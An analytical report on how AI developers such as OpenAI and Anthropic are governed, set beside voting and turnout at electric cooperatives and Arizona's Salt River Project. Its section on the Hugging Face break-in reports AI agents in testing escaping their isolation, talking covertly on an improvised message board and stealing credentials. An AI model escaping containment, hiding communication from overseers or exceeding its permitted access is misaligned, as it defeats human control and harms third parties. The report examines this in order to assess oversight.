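The Safety and Security Committee of the Foundation's board holds most of the practical power. Altman sat on the committee until September 2024, as Morris (2024) reported in *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI’s new safety board*. Under the agreements, the committee oversees safety practices in developing and releasing models. It can require safeguards or halt a release, even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. A contract between the Foundation and the company is supposed to give the committee an effective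 right of approval over safety decisions. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, may attend the company's board meetings and receives everything the directors receive, but he can't be a director of the company.

The attorneys general also kept a role. The Foundation must give California 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a change of mission or a weakening of its right to appoint directors. Bonta's office may hire experts to review such changes at the Foundation's expense. Senior people from the company must meet the office every quarter and keep it informed. Voters elect the attorneys general of both states, so the public already has slight, indirect influence over OpenAI's board, but only in California and Delaware.

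The weak point of this arrangement is the Foundation's independence from the company. OpenAI didn't reply when CalMatters asked what would protect that independence, according to *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025). OpenAI says the two boards overlap to avoid "fragmented governance". But a director who sits on both may later have to judge, for the Foundation, a product plan they approved for the company. The Foundation also owned 26% of the company at the time of the restructuring, a stake then worth about $130 billion. Its wealth therefore grows when the company does, much as the public's would under Sanders's bill.

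In July 2026 the Foundation added two chief executives to both boards: David Vélez of the digital bank Nubank and Robin Vince of the financial company BNY. Both companies are customers that OpenAI profiles on its website, as Not For Private Gain (2026) points out in a later audit of OpenAI's compliance.

The agreements did lead the OpenAI Foundation to appoint at least one director who has long taken catastrophic risk from AI seriously. They required a second director, besides Kolter, to serve on the Foundation's board but not the company's by late October 2026. There was still no such director in September, but the Foundation has since appointed Paul Christiano, who led OpenAI's research on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) until 2021. He joined the safety committee and will be only an observer on the company's board. It isn't obvious that a candidate with his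 background and no public profile would win an election.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The new structure faced a serious test in July 2026, nine months after it took effect. AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating for hacking ability escaped their isolated environments and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Not For Private Gain's audit reconstructs the events from OpenAI's disclosures, press reports and an outside investigation.

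The agents had been talking to one another on an improvised message board since 12 May. A team at OpenAI noticed this in May but did not understand its significance. On 27 June staff linked suspicious activity to the tests but advised that stopping them "was not required". On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI's repair wiped the message board, and the company resumed the tests on 7 July. The agents soon found another way to communicate. About 700 of them then took part in the attack, stealing credentials and copying private code. OpenAI took a week to realise that its models were responsible, and did so only after Hugging Face had made the attack public. OpenAI had not been running its software for monitoring models' reasoning on these tests.

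Employees made all the decisions described in this account. The public record doesn't show whether the Safety and Security Committee knew about the earlier escapes, whether anyone asked it to approve the tests, or whether it had any part in restarting them. OpenAI has said that the committee will oversee its investigation of the incident.

In May 2026 Kolter testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman that the committee had formally requested delays to models twice. He said its requests for more data had held up models on many other occasions, and that nobody at the company had resisted. His testimony is probably the best evidence that an unelected board at an AI developer has slowed anything down. Kolter didn't say which models the committee delayed or what worried it, so outsiders can't tell whether the delays prevented harm.

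But the power to halt a release was of little use in July, because these models were still in testing. The committee's authority also covers safety practices during development, so it could have demanded better isolation or working monitors, but only if it had known about the problem. Its members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that they have dedicated staff. At the same trial Taylor, who chairs both boards, called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization" and described the company as the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety", although the agreements with the attorneys general give the nonprofit a much larger role than grantmaking.

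The difficulty resembles Boeing's. Elected directors would have had to rely on the same employees, who had misjudged what they saw. Hiring investigators who report to the board would help more than changing how its members are chosen, though directors who answer to voters might be more eager to ask for investigators.

Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November under a state law against unfair and unlawful business practices. The suit alleges that OpenAI failed to stop the Hugging Face attack and deceived the public about it and similar incidents. Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). OpenAI replied that the case targets a problem that "every major AI lab" faces (The Straits Times, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). Models from Anthropic and Meta have also gained access to other organisations' systems during tests,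 which gives OpenAI's reply some support, though Not For Private Gain considers OpenAI's incident the most serious. No court has yet ruled on the claims.

Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, reports that OpenAI told Attorney General Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. In its complaint, the state accuses the company of then withholding the details and answering subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information". If that is right, a year of regular meetings under the 2025 agreement did not give Bonta the information he wanted. He can now ask a judge to make OpenAI disclose it, and the state is also seeking court-ordered changes to how the company operates. An elected official can therefore put considerable pressure on a developer without choosing any of its directors, although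 in this case he did so only after the damage had occurred.

### Anthropic's delayed training run

On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei announced in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had postponed training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. No incident had prompted the decision. It was a surprise because, a month earlier, Mowshowitz had interpreted the company's securities filing to mean that Anthropic would not slow down unless the rest of the industry did.

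There seems to be no public record of whether Anthropic's board voted on the delay, or whether the Trust asked for it or knew about it in advance. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes the Trust's original design, which gave it a right to advance notice of certain major company actions, but postponing a training run may not be one of them.

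Anthropic had been a public company for 11 days when it decided on the delay. Investors who disliked the decision could sell their shares but could not vote out the people who made it. At a company with one vote per share, a chief executive who voluntarily gave rivals a six-week advantage might have been at greater risk of removal.

The delay is weak evidence for the Trust, however. Amodei is both the chief executive and one of the founders who hold 50.1% of the general votes, and he appears to have wanted the delay. Boards matter most when they disagree with management, and nobody has reported such a disagreement at Anthropic. The founders would have the same protection from shareholders if they decided to speed up. The Trust's directors could then try to stop them, but the events of 2023 give some reason to doubt that the directors would succeed if the staff sided with the founders.

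The company also gave up little by delaying. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) that the delay would postpone dangerous AI capabilities by a median of two to three days. A much longer pause would be a harder test of the company's structure, because it would threaten the value of employees' shares and the company's ability to pay for the computing power it has ordered.

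### The argument over insulated boards

Anthropic justifies its Trust by arguing that some decisions about AI will affect people far beyond the company, and that directors need the incentives and independence to weigh those effects. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes trustees with relevant expertise and no financial interest in the result. They can support an expensive precaution without worrying about the share price, and, unlike elected directors, they don't have to explain to voters why a popular product is late. They can also read about a dangerous capability without making it public. Kolter's two delays fit this picture fairly well, since nobody had to campaign for them and OpenAI apparently complied without resisting.

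Fan and Nguyen argue that the unusual corporate structures at AI start-ups are full of conflicts of interest. They propose a law requiring every AI company to have a safety committee on its board, so that expert oversight depends less on companies' goodwill. This would extend a committee like OpenAI's to companies such as xAI and Meta, where the founder could otherwise decline to have one. The committee's members would still not be independent of a founder who controls their election.

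The objection to insulated boards is that nobody outside can remove their members. If Anthropic's trustees neglected safety for years, they could go on electing one another, and a member of the public would have no standing to complain and probably no way to find out. The OpenAI Foundation's directors are in a similar position, except that the attorneys general oversee them. Management can also influence a board that is insulated from shareholders. Anthropic's executives chose the first trustees, Altman sits on the board of the Foundation that oversees his company, and people tend to choose successors who resemble them. Management could capture a board in this way without anyone breaking a rule.

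This objection seems right about accountability, but it is less clearly an argument for elections. Nobody can judge the committee's work before the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI hasn't published it, and voters would have the same trouble judging directors they had elected. Not For Private Gain makes the more modest request that OpenAI's first annual report on its mission, which the 2025 agreements require, disclose when the safety committee has intervened, what staff it has and what it knew before the attack. Elected directors might insist on publishing this information, but the two attorneys general could press for it now, because OpenAI has already promised them an annual public report.

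## Rural electric cooperatives: low turnout and entrenched directors

Every customer of an electric cooperative is a member who can vote for its directors, and over a few years the members can replace the whole board. At Anthropic and OpenAI, that power rests with Anthropic's trustees and the OpenAI Foundation's directors, not the public. About 900 cooperatives serve some 42 million Americans this way, many of them since the 1930s, so they offer a long record of what happens when a company's users choose its directors. At most cooperatives very few members vote, and at many the same directors stay for decades.

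### Why regulators leave cooperatives alone

States mostly leave the oversight of electric cooperatives to their members. *Democracy and Dysfunction* (Jeter, Thomas and Wells, 2018) traces this policy to the Rural Electrification Administration (REA), the New Deal agency that financed rural power lines. The REA's 1939 model state law exempted cooperatives from oversight by state utility commissions. It also gave members more power than shareholders usually have, allowing a tenth of them to put any proposal to a vote of the whole membership without the board's approval.

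Federal tax law also assumes that members are in charge. Smith explains that electric cooperatives generally pay no federal income tax if they follow cooperative principles and get at least 85% of their income from members. In a leading decision, a court counted democratic control among those principles. In 2010 the cooperatives' trade association told the Department of Energy that its member cooperatives were "inherently self-regulating".

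The REA didn't trust member elections alone to keep the cooperatives well run. It could veto a cooperative's choice of manager or lawyer, and it sent auditors to check the books. One employee justified the interference by citing the borrowers' "lack of a sense of responsibility". The agency's successor gave up many of its controls in 1995, and few states stepped in. The cooperatives brought power to the countryside while a strict federal lender supervised them, so that achievement is weak evidence of how well elected boards perform when only voters oversee them.

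### How few members vote

The best national figures come from *Just How Democratic are Rural Electric Cooperatives?* (2016), published by the Institute for Local Self-Reliance (ILSR). ILSR is an advocacy group that wants members to take back control of their cooperatives, so it has a reason to stress bad numbers, but it got the voting data from the US Department of Agriculture. In elections between 2006 and 2011, more than 70% of cooperatives had turnout below 10%. Jackson Energy in Kentucky averaged just under 3%, and Roanoke Electric in North Carolina, which ILSR otherwise admires, averaged 4%. Smith notes that even off-year city elections often draw at least 20%.

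Newer figures from individual cooperatives are similar. Interlochen Public Radio's *The obscure elections behind your rural energy bill* found turnout as low as 10% at some Michigan cooperatives in 2026. Easier voting raises turnout somewhat. *Grassroots Democracies?* reports that NineStar Connect, an Indiana cooperative with over 17,000 members, introduced early and online voting and received 1,700 ballots in 2021. That was three times its previous record, but still only about 10% of members. Roanoke also reached about 10% that year, after it let members vote online.

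These percentages probably overstate participation, because they are shares of members rather than of adults. In practice, most cooperatives that Smith describes give one vote to each electricity meter, so four adults who share a meter share one vote, and a business with several meters may have several votes.

Low turnout makes a board seat cheap to win. Suppose a cooperative has 100,000 members, 5% of them vote, and two candidates compete for a seat:

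votes cast = 100,000 × 5% = 5,000

votes needed to win = 5,000 ÷ 2 + 1 = 2,501

The winner needs the support of 2.5% of the members. Where members must vote in person, the share can be far smaller. Tennessee law lets a cooperative hold a valid meeting with 2% of its members or 100 people, whichever is fewer, so in principle 51 people could choose a director for 100,000 members. The cooperative's employees, who are often members, could supply that many votes.

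A few dozen votes can decide a seat on a cooperative's board. In May 2026, a candidate won a seat at the La Plata Electric Association in Colorado by 1,175 votes to 1,117, according to LPEA (2026). If 30 of the winner's supporters had voted for the runner-up instead, the runner-up would have won.

### How directors keep their seats

Customers rarely take over a cooperative, even though, on these numbers, any well-organised group of them should be able to. The election rules are a large part of why takeovers are rare.

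A challenger first has to get on the ballot. Sitting directors usually appoint the committee that nominates candidates. Most cooperatives also accept candidates by petition, but the number of signatures required varies widely. ILSR found that St. Croix Electric required 15, Shenandoah Valley Electric 250, and Jackson Energy more than 500. Incumbents often need no signatures because the committee can renominate them. Jeter and colleagues point out that in Tennessee, petitions are due between 20 and 100 days before the annual meeting, but the cooperative may announce the meeting with as little as five days' notice, so a member who waits for the announcement can miss the deadline.

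Some cooperatives also disqualify candidates for minor reasons. One in Georgia requires them to have at least average credit. Organisers told Smith that Blue Ridge Electric in South Carolina kept a woman off the 2025 ballot for supposedly paying one bill a day late. They said they could not find this rule in the bylaws. Rules like these exclude people who struggle to pay their bills, who have the most to gain from lower ones.

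Winning one seat changes little because most boards stagger their terms. If a third of the seats come up each year, challengers must win at least two years in a row to gain a majority. Removing a director early is even harder. Where a Tennessee cooperative's bylaws don't cover removal, state law requires proof of serious misconduct, such as fraud or actionable negligence.

An election also needs a quorum, the minimum number of members who must take part for a vote to count. If too few take part, there is no election, and the incumbents stay until a meeting has a quorum. Members who stay at home therefore help the incumbents, even if they want new directors.

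*A Question of Power* (Leifermann and Wehner, 1996) describes an annual meeting in the early 1980s at Twin Counties, a cooperative in the Mississippi Delta, which observers from a civil rights campaign attended. Nine members were present. The manager announced that he held 569 proxies, of which 270 were valid, declared a quorum, and used the proxies to re-elect the directors whose terms had expired. At the next annual meeting, about 200 people came to support three challengers, who lost by 1,909 votes to 189. The Southern Regional Council ran the campaign and published this account. The campaign targeted 21 cooperatives and won control of one, Dixie Electric in Louisiana, where bills later fell.

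A proxy is a vote that a member hands to someone else to cast, and proxies have probably done more than any other rule to protect incumbents. Rappahannock Electric in Virginia, which has more than 170,000 members, mails out proxy forms before each annual meeting and enters members who return them in a raffle for prizes such as an iPad. If a member leaves the form blank, the board casts the vote. *Grassroots Democracies?* gives the result for one seat in 2021:

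| Candidate | Votes from members | Proxies cast by the board | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roddy Mitchell | 3,613 | 0 | Lost |
| Eric Paulson | Under 1,807 | 6,049 | Won |

Paulson had come third among the members who cast their own votes. The board's proxies represented only about 3.5% of the membership, but that was more than the roughly 2% who supported Mitchell. The board had also used proxies to decide elections in 2016, 2017 and 2019. A challenger there has to beat the incumbent by more votes than the board holds, and only the board knows in advance how many it is likely to hold.

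Proxies can also make turnout figures meaningless. Citizens Electric in Missouri regularly reported turnout above 90%, more than double the next-highest figure in ILSR's data. Its rules let a board-appointed committee vote on behalf of any member who had once signed a proxy and didn't return a ballot.

A reasonable argument for proxies, which Jeter and colleagues make, is that without them, members who can't attend the meeting have no vote. The REA tried to keep this benefit while preventing abuse. Its model law banned proxies unless a cooperative's bylaws allowed them, and even then nobody could vote on behalf of more than three other members. Smith's simpler answer, a postal ballot, seems right because it lets absent members vote without giving the board proxies to cast.

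The directors elected through this process don't closely match the racial makeup of the membership, at least in the South. Smith cites a 2021 survey of 313 cooperatives in 12 Southern states by ACORN International, a community-organising group. It found that 93% of directors were white and 6% were Black, while the population of those states was 56% white and 20% Black.

Newcomers do win seats at some cooperatives. The Laconia Daily Sun (2026) reported that six candidates ran for three seats at New Hampshire Electric Cooperative in June 2026, and two newcomers won. Most seats at NineStar are contested, and four new directors joined its board in the year it moved voting online. In 2009, Jackson Energy held its first contested election in 71 years. The challenger, Randy Wilson, lost to an incumbent by 740 votes to 151, partly because the cooperative had handed out hundreds of proxies at the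 meeting. It banned proxies soon afterwards, and in 2013 a newcomer beat a sitting director.

### Owners without control

Jeter and colleagues think the trouble goes deeper than election rules. In the early 1930s, the scholars Adolf Berle and Gardiner Means described what they called the separation of ownership and control. Large companies had so many small shareholders that none had much reason to watch the managers, who could then run the business in their own interest. Making customers the owners was supposed to avoid this problem, but Jeter and colleagues argue that cooperatives recreated it in a worse form.

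They argue that it is rational for members not to learn enough to judge a utility's directors, because doing so takes time and one vote among thousands almost never decides anything. Shareholders in an ordinary company face the same problem, but the law has given them several ways around it. An investor can buy a large stake and press for change. If managers do badly enough, the share price falls and someone may buy the company and replace them. Neither can happen in a cooperative, because each member has one vote however much they invest, and members generally can't sell their membership.

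Cooperatives held $55 billion of members' equity in 2017, or nearly $2,900 per member. But members can't withdraw this money when they like, and many don't know it exists, so it gives them little reason to watch the board.

The historical evidence for this argument is strong. In 1937 an REA employee claimed that no cooperative in Indiana, Iowa or Ohio had called an annual meeting to elect a board. Two years later, other REA employees put "self-perpetuation of virtually self-appointed boards" at the top of a list of problems. Attendance at most annual meetings was 20% to 30%, which disappointed the agency but would be exceptionally high now. In a Texas poll from the late 1940s, two thirds of members did not realise they owned their cooperative. Jeter and colleagues quote later examples, including an Alabama cooperative that held no board election for 38 years and one near Fort Worth that borrowed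 a billion dollars to buy a golf course, a hotel and a shopping mall, then went bankrupt.

Jeter and colleagues' financial evidence is weaker. They compared 2015 tax filings from 26 cooperatives with industry averages for investor-owned utilities. Net profit margins averaged about 3% at the four Tennessee cooperatives and 7% at the others, compared with 8% for the investor-owned companies over several years. Ten of the 26 cooperatives returned no profits to members. They suggest that these results could reflect inefficiency or managers spending money on themselves. But they concede that a low margin doesn't prove inefficiency at an organisation with a different mission, and that contracts with the federal Tennessee Valley Authority may forbid the Tennessee cooperatives from paying anything out. A nonprofit will also have a lower margin if it charges its customers less, so a low margin isn't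 necessarily a sign of failure.

They propose either letting outside companies take over badly run cooperatives, or giving cooperatives a new mission, rural broadband, with a strong federal regulator to supervise them. Neither proposal relies on higher turnout. They think voters need help from someone with a large financial stake or legal authority.

This is a serious problem for El-Sayed's plan. Its voters need not own any part of an AI developer, so they would have even less financial reason than cooperative members to study the candidates. They might care more about AI than about electricity, but worrying about AI in general doesn't help a voter judge which candidate would read a test report carefully. Investors would also find it very hard to replace a board with a public majority, so the plan would weaken one check on managers before anyone knew whether voters would provide another.

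### Pedernales before and after its scandal

Pedernales Electric Cooperative, in the Texas Hill Country, is the best-known case of capture by insiders and the best test of reform. Its problems dated back to Lyndon Johnson, who dominated it as a young congressman. By the 2000s some directors had served for as long as 40 years, helped by a nominating committee that they appointed and that voted members' proxies.

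ILSR's *Re-Member-ing the Electric Cooperative* (Farrell, Grimley and Stumo-Langer, 2016) traces the scandal to a member who asked about putting solar panels on his roof. He wanted to raise the matter with the board but could not find out who the directors were. Other members and local newspapers investigated and found that the 17 directors were paying themselves a combined total of over $1 million a year. After members sued, a court convicted the general manager of felony theft and money laundering.

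Decades of board elections had exposed none of this. Reporters, a lawsuit and pressure from state legislators forced the old board out. Elections became useful only after that, because members could fill the empty seats with reformers. The new board abolished proxy voting, opened its meetings and records, and adopted a members' bill of rights.

The reforms have lasted. An independent company now runs the elections. Directors may serve up to four three-year terms, and in 2025 the limit ended a director's service for the first time, The Highlander (2025) reported. A year later, the board's president, Emily Pataki, also had to leave because of the limit. Both seats up for election in 2026 were contested, and the winners got 55% and 53% of the vote. The Highlander's *Electric cooperative board election underway* (2026) explains that Pedernales also enters voters in a draw for credits of up to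 $400 on their bills. Rappahannock's raffle, by contrast, rewards members for returning a form that may give their vote to the board.

Turnout at Pedernales Electric Cooperative hardly changed. In 2017, 6,201 of 71,095 eligible members voted, or 8.7%, according to Community Impact (2017). A man from the company that collected the ballots called this "a very good voting percentage" by cooperative standards. Turnout was about 7.3% in 2026, according to Hays Free Press' *Pedernales Electric Cooperative members elect Carlos St. James, reelect Mark Ekrut*.

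Pedernales has about the same turnout as many badly run cooperatives, but its directors face real opponents and have to leave after 12 years. This suggests that turnout matters less than whether challengers can get on the ballot and find out what the board has been doing. The board's decisions after the reforms were mixed. It set a goal of getting 30% of its power capacity from renewables by 2020, but its more conservative directors also added a fixed monthly charge and blocked rebates for renewable energy and efficiency.

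### Kauai and its solar plant

Kauai Island Utility Cooperative in Hawaii is the usual example of a cooperative that works as intended. Its turnout averaged 31% between 2006 and 2011, among the highest in the country, and ranged from the low 20s to 43%. According to ILSR, its elections are designed to be easy to follow and hard to rig. The cooperative publishes a guide and videos from all the candidates, lets members vote by phone, online, by post or in person, and has an outside agency count the ballots.

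It also adopted new technology early. By 2016 it got nearly 40% of its energy from renewable sources and was working on the country's first utility-scale plant combining solar panels with battery storage. ILSR partly credits members' engagement.

That may be right, but Kauai had other advantages. Electricity there was extremely expensive, which made solar power more attractive and gave members a reason to pay attention. Hawaii is also one of the seven states that fully regulate cooperatives, so oversight of Kauai's cooperative has never depended on voters alone.

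Kauai's board may also have been freer to act. Most cooperatives that distribute power have to buy nearly all of it from one supplier under contracts that can last for decades. NineStar must buy 95% of its power from one supplier until 2060. When Kit Carson Electric in New Mexico wanted to leave its contract, the supplier first asked for $132 million. Farrell and colleagues note that the leaders in renewable energy often have no such contract. Smith blames unaccountable boards for cooperatives' heavy use of coal, but a newly elected board that wanted to stop burning coal might find its predecessors had already committed the money. Reformers elected to an AI developer's board could be similarly constrained by long-term contracts for computing power, which the company can only pay for by selling more AI.

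Evidence about safety investment is harder to find. Plumas-Sierra, a cooperative in northeastern California, kept its power on for all but 19 hours of the month-long Dixie wildfire in 2021. *Grassroots Democracies?* credits a power plant the cooperative had built years earlier and measures to protect its lines. Members there question the directors at a two-day annual meeting and run into them at the supermarket. This is encouraging, but it is a single case, and there is no sign that members had asked for either precaution.

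### Does low turnout mean that members are satisfied?

Directors can reply that members don't vote because they are content. When reporters asked about the empty meetings of the Delta Electric Power Association in Mississippi, its general manager called them "a vote of confidence in the board". More recently, members of Flathead Electric in Montana seemed to regard uncontested elections as a waste of money. Daily Inter Lake's *Incumbent trustees reelected to Flathead Electric Cooperative board* (2026) reports that about 90% of those who cast ballots agreed to let the cooperative skip elections when every seat is uncontested. One such election had cost about $62,000.

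If the directors are right, turnout should rise when members become unhappy, and sometimes it does. Jan TenBruggencate, who chaired Kauai's board, told ILSR that turnout jumps when prices are too high or an issue is contentious. An observer in the 1940s found that members would act only when something was seriously wrong. A Michigan woman who lost power for two weeks after an ice storm in 2025 was planning in 2026 to run for her cooperative's board.

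But many unhappy members don't vote. When Randy Wilson campaigned at Jackson Energy, he found that people cared only about "that damned electric bill", yet fewer than 2% of them voted. Delta charged households more than twice the rate that large farms paid for irrigation. When dissatisfied members came to vote in 1983, the directors walked out of the meeting and re-elected themselves two months later. People who don't know they are members can't be expressing confidence in the directors by not voting. TenBruggencate himself said it would be "convenient" for directors to read low turnout as approval, and suggested that members might instead be frustrated or feel unqualified to choose.

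The satisfaction argument is therefore partly true. Turnout can stay low for years and then rise sharply when something goes wrong, provided that the rules let challengers stand and members can see the problem. Members see a rate increase on their monthly bills, but the Pedernales directors' pay stayed hidden for years.

Most AI hazards would be hidden in the same way, but users would notice a delayed release or a higher subscription price. If AI users voted as cooperative members do, the sharpest rises in turnout might therefore come from users voting against directors who had chosen caution.

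### Larger cooperatives and larger electorates

Turnout tends to be lower in larger cooperatives. ILSR found that small, remote ones, such as Kauai and several in Alaska, often reached 20% to 30%, while those around large cities were often below 5%. Size may not be the only cause, because cooperatives near cities have also absorbed suburbs whose newcomers never chose to join and think of the cooperative as just another utility. But a candidate can't meet 100,000 people in person, and in a large electorate each member has even less reason to think that one vote will matter. A large electorate isn't always indifferent, though. Salt River Project, a much larger public utility in Arizona, had record turnout in 2026.

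An AI developer's electorate would be larger than any of these, and its voters would live much farther apart. It would resemble a suburban cooperative's electorate more than Kauai's, since most users signed up for a product and have no other connection with the company or one another. One advantage of a large electorate is that a few dozen employees could not decide the result. If a developer had 100 million users and 5% of them voted, a candidate would need just over 2.5 million votes for a majority.

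The company would still control the voting app, however, and could let users tick a box to have the board vote for them. Suppose 3.5% of 100 million users ticked it, about the share whose proxies Rappahannock's board held in 2021. The board could then cast 3.5 million votes for its preferred candidate. If another 5 million users voted themselves in a two-way race, a challenger would need more than 4.25 million of their votes, or 85%, to win.

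## Salt River Project: who may vote, and the record turnout of 2026

The Salt River Project (SRP) supplies electricity or water to more than two million people around Phoenix, Arizona. Only people who own land in its district can vote for its board, and in most contests they get one vote per acre. National political groups campaigned in the April 2026 board election, and nearly five times as many people voted as in 2024. But turnout was still below 6%, and the acreage rule probably decided who became the board's president.

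### One acre, one vote

According to Salt River Project's *SRP Announces 2026 Board and Council Election Results* (2026), SRP consists of a private water company, formed in 1903, and a public power district, formed in 1937. The power district's board approves its budget and sets its electricity prices, whereas a state commission sets prices for Arizona's other big utilities. A separate elected council of 30 members amends the bylaws and fills vacancies on the board.

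The voting rule dates from the construction of Theodore Roosevelt Dam in the early 1900s. Settlers pledged their land as collateral for a federal loan, and those with more land got more votes, as an SRP spokeswoman explains in Mesa Legend's *SRP election saw high turnout, Turning Point loses majority*. The power district adopted the same system in 1937. With votes weighted by acreage, landowners elect its president, vice-president and ten of its 14 directors, each of whom represents one division of the district. In 1976 the district added four at-large directors, who represent the whole area. For those seats, each eligible property has one vote.

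Suppose that one person owns a house on a quarter of an acre, another owns a 40-acre farm, and a third rents a flat, all in the same division:

| Voter | Votes for president, vice-president and division director | Votes for each at-large director |
|---|---|---|
| Homeowner, 0.25 acres | 0.25 | 1 |
| Farmer, 40 acres | 40 | 1 |
| Renter | 0 | 0 |

The farmer's ballot for president counts as much as those of 160 such homeowners, and most homeowners have even less voting weight than these. Not Our Water, which campaigns to change the rules, reports in *Acres flipped the only races Clean Energy lost* (2026) that the average eligible property carries about a seventh of a vote and the largest carries 67.32 votes.

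Customers outside the district's boundary can't vote either, although SRP set up an advisory panel for them in 2019. But some people who buy electricity from a rival company can vote because they own land inside the boundary, according to Sierra Club's *What you need to know about the upcoming SRP elections* (2024).

The rule made sense when landowners stood to lose their farms if the project failed. It works much like voting in an ordinary company, where people who invest more get more votes. The US Supreme Court upheld it by five votes to four in *Ball v. James* in 1981. But the financial argument for it has weakened. Since 1971 SRP has issued only revenue bonds, which it repays from its income, according to a legal briefing for the new board minuted in the August edition of Salt River Project's *District Board Meeting Notice and Agenda* (2026). It has paid off all its general obligation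 bonds, a kind of debt that usually relies on the power to tax. Renters now help repay SRP's debts through their electricity bills, but landowners still elect the board that does the borrowing.

SRP's managers defended the system in a 2023 presentation, recorded in Salt River Project's *District Meeting Notice and Agenda* (2026). They said that it also reflects water rights attached to the land, and that customers outside the boundary get the same prices and service as those inside. Equal treatment is worth something, but customers without a vote still have no say in how high prices are.

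### The campaign

Supporters of renewable energy made their first gains in the at-large seats. They won two in 2016 and held all four after a later election, according to Randazzo, in *Solar advocates appear to have bounced 2 incumbents off SRP board*. At that point they held none of the ten acreage seats. By early 2026 they held six of the board's 14 seats.

Turning Point Action joined the contest in 2025. It is the political arm of Turning Point USA, the right-wing group that Charlie Kirk co-founded, and is best known for mobilising young conservatives behind Donald Trump. Its chief operating officer, Tyler Bowyer, wanted to keep the board from adopting "Green New Deal policies", which he said would raise prices. According to Axios' *Turning Point Action turns focus to SRP board election*, he also said the work would help the group organise for 2028, so it had a reason to invest in the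 race beyond electricity policy.

Turning Point registered voters and canvassed for months. Its ally was Arizonans for Responsible Growth, a political action committee (PAC) run by a construction executive. Two winning council candidates claim on their website, SRP Dark Money, that the PAC spent over $219,000 and Turning Point spent millions (*We Won*, 2026), but the candidates were opponents of both groups.

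The opposing slate was called the Clean Energy Team. Its supporters included a labour group, a Democratic women's organisation and the Jane Fonda Climate PAC, which the actress founded. Plautz (2026) reports in *Turning Point turbocharged this Arizona utility race* that Google and NextEra Energy, a large power company, also intervened.

Data centres were one of the main issues. SRP expects to need at least double its generating capacity within a decade, partly to supply them. Associated Press' *Renewable energy advocates make gains* (2026) reports that the Clean Energy Team accused the sitting majority of being too eager to build gas plants, raise prices and welcome data centres. The team's opponents warned of blackouts without gas. Construction firms and data-centre developers backed the opposing candidates for president and vice-president, Chris Dobson and Barry Paceley. So a company that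 builds frontier AI has already involved itself in a utility's board election, and it would have far more at stake in an election for its own board.

The safety of SRP's dams, or of the nuclear power that provides 18% of its energy, does not seem to have been an issue.

### A record turnout of under 6%

Early reports gave about 36,000 voters on 7 April, against 7,500 in 2024. The official count, in the May edition of Salt River Project's *District Board Meeting Notice and Agenda* (2026), was 37,367 ballots, the most in SRP's history. SRP did not publish turnout as a share of eligible owners, but its figures allow an estimate. It received 56,127 valid requests for early ballots, which it put at about 8.5% of potentially eligible properties:

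eligible properties = 56,127 ÷ 8.5% ≈ 660,000

turnout = 37,367 ÷ 660,000 ≈ 5.7%

If the number of properties was similar in 2024, turnout then was about 1.1%. Turnout in most electric cooperatives is below 10%, and so was SRP's record turnout in 2026. Arizona Capitol Times' *Clean energy majority takes over SRP board, Turning Point falls short* says that about 40,000 people were eligible to vote, which would put turnout above 90%, but SRP's own records rule that out.

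Nearly everyone who voted had asked SRP for a ballot, and owners returned 65% of the ballots it mailed. The main obstacle to turnout was therefore getting owners to ask for one. Organisations with money and canvassers can help with that, and two were competing to do so.

Turnout was higher when measured by land. Voters cast 9,534 acreage votes, or 11% of the eligible total, so people with more land were more likely to vote. Not Our Water calculates that more than half of owners with at least ten acres voted, compared with about 6% of those with less than a quarter of an acre. Its count of returned ballots is higher than SRP's, so these rates are probably not exact, but the official totals support the pattern.

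### Two ways of counting the same ballots

The Clean Energy Team won five of the seven board seats up for election, which gave it eight of the 14 directors. It lost the presidency and vice-presidency to Dobson and Paceley, whom Turning Point had endorsed. Voters across the whole district decided four contests, two by acreage and two by property:

| Contest | How votes counted | Clean Energy Team | Main opponent |
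|---|---|---|---|
| President | By acre | Sandra Kennedy, 4,019 (42%) | Chris Dobson, 5,442 (58%) |
| Vice-president | By acre | Casey Clowes, 3,551 (38%) | Barry Paceley, 4,568 (48%) |
| At-large seat 12 | By property | Krista O'Brien, 23,496 (66%) | Rusty Kennedy, 12,251 (34%) |
| At-large seat 14 | By property | Kathy Mohr-Almeida, 23,165 (65%) | Kelly Cooper, 12,581 (35%) |

Not Our Water concludes that the Clean Energy Team lost the top two offices because of acreage voting. This is likely but not certain, because the races had different candidates and some voters may have liked both O'Brien and Dobson. If each property had had one vote for president, Dobson would have needed about a quarter of O'Brien's voters to win, even with the support of everyone who voted against O'Brien. If nobody split their ticket, Dobson's voters had an average of about 0.44 acres each, and Kennedy's had 0.17.

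The acreage rule didn't always help Turning Point's side. The Clean Energy Team also won three division seats, where votes count by the acre. Autumn Johnson, who runs a solar trade association, told Arizona Capitol Times that her allies had concentrated on those divisions while Turning Point put too much effort into the district-wide contests. In Division 4, Lupe Conchas beat a sitting director by 77.26 votes to 53.48, with only around 2% of the division's acreage taking part. The margin was about 24 acres, so one owner of a medium-sized farm could have reversed the result and prevented the new majority.

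### Voting by party

SRP's ballots don't show candidates' parties, but many voters seem to have voted along party lines anyway. Valorie Smith, a first-time SRP voter, told Mesa Legend that she wanted directors who favoured sustainable energy and that she didn't like Turning Point. Chuck Coughlin, a political consultant, said that Turning Point "became the turnout mechanism" for people who opposed it. Bowyer also described the result in party terms, saying in Axios' *Clean energy team prevails in SRP board election* (2026) that the "radicals" had won only in "deep blue areas".

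Johnson attributes the increase more to anger about rising electricity bills. Both explanations are probably partly right. But bills alone are unlikely to have increased the vote fivefold in two years, since many cooperative members who complain about their bills still don't vote.

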